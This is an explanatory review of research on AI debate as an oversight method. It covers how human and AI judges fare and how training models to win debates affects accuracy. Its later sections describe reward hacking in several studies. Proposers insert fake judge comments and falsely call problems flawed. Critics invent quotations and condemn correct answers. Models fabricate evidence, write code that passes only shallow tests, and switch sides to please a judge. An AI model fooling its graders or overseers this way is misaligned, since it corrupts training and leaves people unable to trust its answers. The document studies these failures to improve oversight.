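These studies come close to the missing test of whether a persuasion contest favours the truth, since they assigned right and wrong answers to debaters and counted who won. The true side won more than 80% of the time. But software had verified the quotations, so the judges could rely on them. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A tournament debate about economic policy usually has no equivalent safeguard, so the true side's advantage there could be much smaller.

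### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have opinions about COVID-19, unlike the plot of a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. People who read debates were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

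In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five experiments on less familiar topics. Participants first said what they believed on a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal.

Each participant then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and given up because they weren't viable. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued for three rounds in statements of up to 100 words. The judges weren't experts and were told not to look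 anything up, but no text was hidden from them.

| What the judges did | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate and discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
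| Majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The only statistically significant changes were the improvements in the first row and the two voting rows. The first row covers only 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one.

Some of that gain may be due to chance. This group started below 50%, while most of the others started near it, and people who were guessing would tend to do better on a second guess. But if the 23 people who changed their answers had only been guessing again, 13 or 14 of the changes should have been corrections, and 19 or more would be corrections about once in 70 tries. So the debates probably did help. The final accuracy is still poor, since random guesses on 92 questions would give 53 or more right answers about one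 time in 11.

The 80 judges who tried consultancy became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. After debates, judges were more accurate as well as more confident, with average confidence rising from 58 to 68.

The 65.3% for weighted voting comes from 72 groups of three that the researchers put together afterwards, using people who had read the same debate. Giving more weight to confident judges produced the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, so the weighting itself made little difference. Voting helps for a more basic reason. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability

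0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when judges are mostly right and lowers it when they are mostly wrong, which is why it matters that the debate comes before the vote. People who discussed a debate with one another did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

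Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates, all weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones.

The stronger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a skilled debater could talk them out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which similarly found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. AI judges are cheap, but on this evidence developers can't assume that debate will help these judges as it helps people.

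### Would experienced debaters make better judges?

Michael and colleagues' judges, most of whom had debated competitively, were right 84% of the time. Khan and colleagues' annotators, who weren't chosen for debating experience, were right 88% of the time. This difference doesn't show that debaters are worse judges, because the first group judged human debaters and the second judged AI models, under different rules. A limited search of research papers found no study that compared judges with and without debate experience, and none that randomly assigned people to a course in judging and then tested them on AI debates.

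There is a reasonable case for hiring debaters as judges. Michael and colleagues classified the mistakes in the roughly 24 human debates that judges got wrong. In about nine, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. Debaters get a lot of practice writing down every claim and checking whether anyone answered it. They have also had to defend cases they thought were false, so they may notice when someone quotes half a sentence or answers a slightly different question.

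However, 15 of the 19 people in that study had at least a year of competitive debating, so experience evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes, even if it teaches people to exploit an audience's intuitions. In about seven of the 24 debates, the dishonest debater successfully appealed to one of the judge's mistaken intuitions.

Experience as an adjudicator may be more relevant than experience as a speaker. The adjudicators in Schwardmann and colleagues' study, who had no side to argue, were somewhat more accurate than the debaters. Judging and advocacy may therefore train different habits, although the adjudicators may just have known more.

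But tournament adjudication has no answer key. After a round at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), an adjudicator finds out whether the rest of her panel agreed with her, but not whether the winning side was right. She can learn to predict other adjudicators, but if they all favor fluent speakers, practice will strengthen that bias in her too.

Adjudicators also learn to judge which side debated better, not which answer is true. Suppose an adjudicator named Omar is judging an AI debate about whether a pilot in a story crashed on purpose. The model arguing that it was an accident is well organised and answers every point. The other is muddled and ignores two objections, but it quotes a line in which the pilot switches off the landing system. At a tournament, Omar might well give the round to the first model for its better performance. Here he should decide whether the pilot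 meant to crash, and the quotation matters more to that decision than everything else in the transcript.

WUDC's rules against judges using their own expertise or completing a team's argument are fair to the speakers, but a judge in an AI debate doesn't owe the models fairness. If she knows that one of them has a date wrong, she should use that knowledge.

A debater's silence is harder to interpret, because the judge first has to estimate how good the debaters are. In policy debate, an ignored argument usually counts as conceded. That rule may suit the strongest AI debaters, since a capable opponent who could refute a claim would do so. It fails with weaker debaters. In about 11 of the 24 mistaken verdicts, the honest debater did not make good use of evidence in the story.

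### Practice with an answer key

Better training would use questions with known answers, tell the judge each time whether she was right, and score her confidence as well as her choice. Michael and colleagues did all of this to help their judges adjust, though they did not test it against other kinds of practice. A judge's score for a debate was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she had asked for another round. Someone who says 50% at the start scores −1, and a perfect score is 0. The second term discourages her from dragging the debate out until the models have quoted the whole story.

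Logarithmic scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A judge with that record who always says 99% scores −0.81 on average, not counting the penalty for extra rounds. If she lowers her stated confidence to 88%, her average improves to −0.53, even though she gets no more debates right. Adjudicators who only rank teams don't get this feedback on their confidence.

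Parrish and colleagues' second study shows that scoring can affect how reliable judges' answers are. The study first rewarded judges for abstaining when they were less than 60% sure, and later raised this threshold to 75%. Among judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, and right answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%. These judges answered less often, but gave 4.9 right answers for each wrong one instead of 3.5.

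Developers can raise accuracy by discarding verdicts that judges are unsure of. When Khan and colleagues dropped debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%.

There is less evidence that feedback teaches people to judge arguments. The online workers in Parrish and colleagues' first study learned after every question whether they had been right, and their accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. But accuracy rose about as much for workers who saw no arguments, so the improvement probably came from getting used to the task. Khan and colleagues' annotators got no feedback after their initial training and still did very well.

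Some judging mistakes can be fixed without training. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so the honest debater had no chance to reply. The organisers could require another round.

Selecting good judges may also achieve more than training average ones. In Michael and colleagues' study, the best two judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. Two judges of average ability would do that about once in 500 tries. They were the best of a larger group, so luck probably helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI systems, suggests studying how the most successful judges work and training models to imitate them.

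Khan and colleagues chose their annotators without using the right answers. They recruited and trained 30 people, then kept 21 based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. This method is attractive for questions without an answer key, but, as with a tournament panel, agreement is a sign of accuracy only if most of the judges are usually right.

A proper trial of judge training would now be fairly cheap, because AI models can supply the debates. The trial could randomly assign volunteers, half of them experienced debaters, to three groups. One group would judge practice debates and see the right answer and their score after each one. Another would judge the same debates but learn only how a panel had voted, as at a tournament. The third would get no practice. If everyone then judged 20 new debates, around 80 people per group should be enough to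 detect a five-point improvement, assuming moderate differences in ability. That would require 4,800 test verdicts, fewer than the 6,476 that Khan and colleagues collected.

The new debates should be on subjects that didn't come up in practice, because learning how science-fiction plots usually turn out won't help a judge much with medicine. They should also include debaters that have practised against the trained judges. Irving and Askell warn that, once the judge is fixed, debaters will learn either to help her or to exploit her weaknesses. For example, a course that taught people to distrust long, fluent answers might work well until the models learned to give short, hesitant ones.

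## What happens when AI models are trained by arguing?

Irving and colleagues originally proposed AI debate as a way to train models, so that each verdict would change how a model argued and answered the next time. Most of the experiments with human judges did not train the models and only tested whether a debate helped the judge choose the right answer. Training models this way also raises the question of how competing changes the debaters, which people ask about debating societies too.

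### From a verdict to a changed model

Developers do this kind of training with reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one. Over many repetitions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the scores come from people or from a program that imitates people's ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if another AI model does the scoring.

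In debate training, a model's score depends on whether it persuades a judge while an opponent argues against it. The opponent is usually a copy of the model that improves along with it, which is called self-play. The judge normally stays the same during training.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. Right answers become more common only if they win more often than wrong ones. If wrong answers can win too, the model may learn to score well with its grader without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

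### When winning rewards the truth

Suppose a developer trains a model on maths problems, and the judge gives 1 point for each answer it accepts and nothing for the rest. The model can work a problem through, which produces the right answer 60% of the time. Or it can bluff, by writing a polished solution that is always wrong. Its average reward is

working: 0.6a + 0.4c

bluffing: b

where a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, c is the share of honest mistakes it accepts, and b is the share of bluffs it accepts. The table shows three judges.

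| Judge | Right answers accepted | Honest mistakes accepted | Bluffs accepted | Reward for working | Reward for bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Easily impressed | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Harsh | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the model starts by working through nearly every problem, the first two judges look equally good, because each gives the correct verdict 86% of the time. But the second judge rewards bluffing more than working through problems. Once training has led the model to bluff every time, this judge accepts 70% of its answers, up from 62%, and all of them are wrong. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

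The harsh judge gives the correct verdict only 72% of the time at the start, yet it rewards working more than bluffing. Most of its errors are rejections of right answers, which withhold a reward but don't reward anything worse. But if this judge accepted fewer than about 43% of right answers, bluffing would bring more reward than working.

Problem difficulty also matters. If the model could solve only one problem in ten, even the careful judge would give it more for bluffing (0.30) than for working (0.27).

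Debate is meant to improve these numbers by adding a critic. Suppose the critic points out the holes in bluffs, so that the easily impressed judge accepts only 35% of them, along with 85% of right answers and 10% of honest mistakes. Working now earns 0.55 and bluffing earns 0.35. But the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a right one. If it learns to discredit right answers until the judge accepts only half of them, working earns 0.34 and bluffing again earns slightly more.

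### Unintended sophistry

A well-known experiment seemed to show a model learning to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They then hired people to check the output. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run tests.

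Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly raised the share of correct answers. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. For questions about stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one way of scoring the model during training, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

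The story model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model, whose reward depended on passing two simple tests, learned to write tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. Wen and colleagues called this "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, because nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone.

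The word "unintended" has since been disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. According to their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the training software cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length, and the program that scored the answers never received the story. A model given only the first tenth of a story can often do no better than produce an answer that sounds as if it had read the rest.

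When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and room for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy dropped but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. They did not repeat the tests with people. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where about 30% of task descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source.

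The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces sophistry, though they are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its grader can check the facts.

### The first gains from self-play

In the same month, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) of New York University reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training models to win debates could help a judge. They used the same kind of hidden-story debate as Michael and colleagues, with a version of GPT-4 as judge and two copies of a much smaller model as debaters.

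At each turn, the software generated two speeches and played the debate out from both. Training then made the model favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Training never showed the model which answers were correct. Over the course of training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate.

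Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model for consultancy, in which it argues without an opponent. It too became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultant apparently quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first.

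The debater's skills also carried over to a different judge better than the consultant's did. Versions of the debater that beat others before the first judge almost always beat them before the second too (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to please one particular judge.

Judges were right 68% of the time when they read one consultant and 77% when they read a debate. When they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, they were right 75% of the time. Most of the benefit came from having a case for each side. Opponents don't seem to have exposed each other's mistakes much, though defenders of debating would probably credit the improvement to that.

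Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could show only that the judge chose better, not whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A trained critic against reward hacking

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that debate training can reduce reward hacking (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems similar to those in a demanding American school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older AI system to train a stronger one.

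The model wrote a solution as proposer, then argued against it as critic within a word limit. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

The study compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the judge read the solution without a critique. It also compared debate with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate ceiling.

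| Training method | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began adding fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions, and it sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, the fake comments appeared in about 90% of its answers. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

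With a critic, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts. The judge's verdicts continued to match the truth for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

Kenton and colleagues put the benefit at 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

Like the 44% increase in critical thinking, this figure sounds larger than it is. The actual gain is about two percentage points, and the figure is imprecise because it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

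The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak. To stop training the baseline at 72.6%, a developer would need the right answers to tell when accuracy had peaked, and with those answers they wouldn't need a judge. Without them, a developer would naturally keep training while the reward rises, even as the baseline becomes less accurate. Comparing the two peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

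Two simpler remedies did not work. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

### Critics that fool the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments without word limits, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers got their good results by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players.

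A word limit is a crude remedy because some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. It also didn't stop the critic from producing misleading criticism. Late in training, the critic rarely accepted a correct solution. It often pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to call flaws catastrophic. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations.

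Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour when they trained a different model on easier maths problems, as reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In longer debates, the critic would first agree with the proposer and then argue against it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

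The payoff example shows that a proposer can improve even while the judge is getting worse. Suppose the critic's abuse halves every acceptance rate of the careful judge. The reward for working is then 0.31, still about twice the 0.15 for bluffing. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, and a judge that is equally harsh on all answers can preserve them. The danger is that the critic may discredit right answers more effectively than wrong ones.

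Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their contest, which give the critic no reason to be honest and always let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would work or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones.

### Does anyone need to argue back?

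In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a less adversarial form of debate, in which the critic could choose to agree with the proposer's answer. They ran five pairs of models, each with a debater stronger than the judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. They did not train the models, so the experiment shows only whether a critic helps a judge label answers as right or wrong.

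In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. By the logic of the payoff example, this is the most useful kind of improvement for training.

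In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge mostly stopped checking for itself. One of these judges verified the answer in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in less than a third when it had one. It tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking whether it was true.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate at least 94% of the time. This agrees with what Arnesen and colleagues found about refutation. But Kenton and colleagues found that letting the proposer reply helped during training when the judge was weakened. Proposers trained this way did almost as well as those trained with the standard judge and no reply. Perhaps a reply helps only when the judge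 can't check the criticism itself.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training with less computation by generating many answers and keeping those the judge rates highest. On programming and formal maths, selecting answers this way misled the judge, and adding a critic largely prevented this. Selecting the best critiques as well did not measurably improve accuracy. However, Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that an untrained critic was no better than no critic.

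Both results could be right. Picking the best of 20 answers puts much less pressure on a critic than full training does, so a fixed critic might be good enough until the proposer learns its weaknesses. The experiments also used different tasks, and Arcadia's covered only 28 questions.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Some AI debates assign sides as strictly as a tournament does. Carro and colleagues told each model in their 2026 experiments with human judges that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". Arnesen and colleagues trained their model on both sides of each question, which is close to switch-side debating. In the Google DeepMind experiment, only the critic had a fixed task. The proposer could give any answer, so it never had to defend one it judged wrong.

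Letting a model choose its side doesn't guarantee sincerity. In their 2025 study of contested questions, Carro and colleagues also asked the four models which side they wanted to defend. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's opinion, the model often switched to the side it expected the judge to favour. The models rarely switched when they were given no description. High-school debaters face the same temptation when they read that their judge is a Marxist.

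The models may have had an advantage when arguing for what they believed because the AI judge already agreed with them, rather than because they were sincere. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that its own opinions decided many of the debates. Models with similar training plausibly share most of their opinions, so a model arguing for its own belief may usually have been arguing for the judge's too. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's opinions beforehand, so we can't tell whether this explains the advantage.

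### Maths problems and motions

The best evidence for debate training comes from maths, where each problem has a right answer, unlike most debating motions. But developers mainly want to use it on tasks that are more like motions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention writing quality, open-ended research and whether code will be easy to maintain, and call such tasks "fuzzy" because no program can check the result. On these tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound criticism from an impressive one, and researchers will find it harder to notice when the judge has failed.

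Even in maths, the critic improved only slowly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it, in a side experiment, for leading the judge to the correct verdict. When they rewarded it simply for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do that reasonably well. Knowing the answer and persuading a judge of it seem to be separate skills for models, as they are for people.

### One hour against 50,000 debates

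The shifts in belief that Schwardmann and colleagues found came from a single round, but training an AI model involves far more. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at each step, so a run of 100 steps costs about $250 and contains 51,200 debates, as many as a student debating 100 times a year would have in 512 years.

The model also faces the same judge every time. A tournament debater meets a new panel in most rounds, so she has little chance to learn one judge's blind spots, though she can learn tastes that many judges share. During training, a model has tens of thousands of chances to find a phrase that persuades its one judge. Developers could change judges during training, but judges trained in similar ways may have the same weaknesses.

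Tricks for persuading a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than knowledge does. Kenton and colleagues found that the model's skill at earning the judge's approval transferred from its training problems to new ones better than its skill at getting right answers. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every question, while each maths problem needs its own method. Similarly, a confident tone helps a human debater on every motion, while what she learns about hospital fees helps her mainly on motions about health care.

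### Do a model's beliefs shift?

A human debater keeps her shifted beliefs after the debate. A model's weights don't change during a debate, so only training can change how it answers in later conversations.

It is also less clear what a model believes. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues counted an answer as a belief if the model usually gave it and kept to it when they reworded the question. They dropped 155 of their original 300 questions because at least one of the four models failed this test.

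By this modest standard, the proposer in the Google DeepMind experiment did change its beliefs, and they became more accurate. Nothing comparable is known about a model trained on assigned sides. Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy, not the debater's opinions. If self-persuasion works on models as it does on people, each debate would pull the model towards the side it had defended, but training on both sides of every question should roughly cancel this out. Researchers could check by privately asking the model for probabilities before and after training.

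Habits are a more serious concern than opinions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics that "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and told others to find the strongest evidence against the proposer. After training, both kinds of critic behaved the same way, because both earned rewards only when the judge rejected a solution. Training overrode bad instructions just as thoroughly, and proposers told to give wrong answers ended up about as accurate as the rest. A student who cares about more than the ranking may follow her coach's advice about fairness even when it loses her a round, but nothing similar kept the models following their instructions.

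### After the contest

Training AI models by debate differs most clearly from human debating in its purpose. A school runs a debating club to benefit its debaters, so it would be alarmed if half of them learned to invent quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

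But they can't throw away the critic, because in this experiment the critic and the proposer were the same model. The model people would use for maths has also been trained, over thousands of rounds, to make correct solutions look wrong. Ellis and Hovagimian's worry that debating habits spread applies here too, and it is easier to test on a model than on a student. Researchers could give the trained model 500 correct proofs, ask it to review them with no judge and no contest, and count the flaws it invents. They could then do the same with a copy trained only as a proposer.
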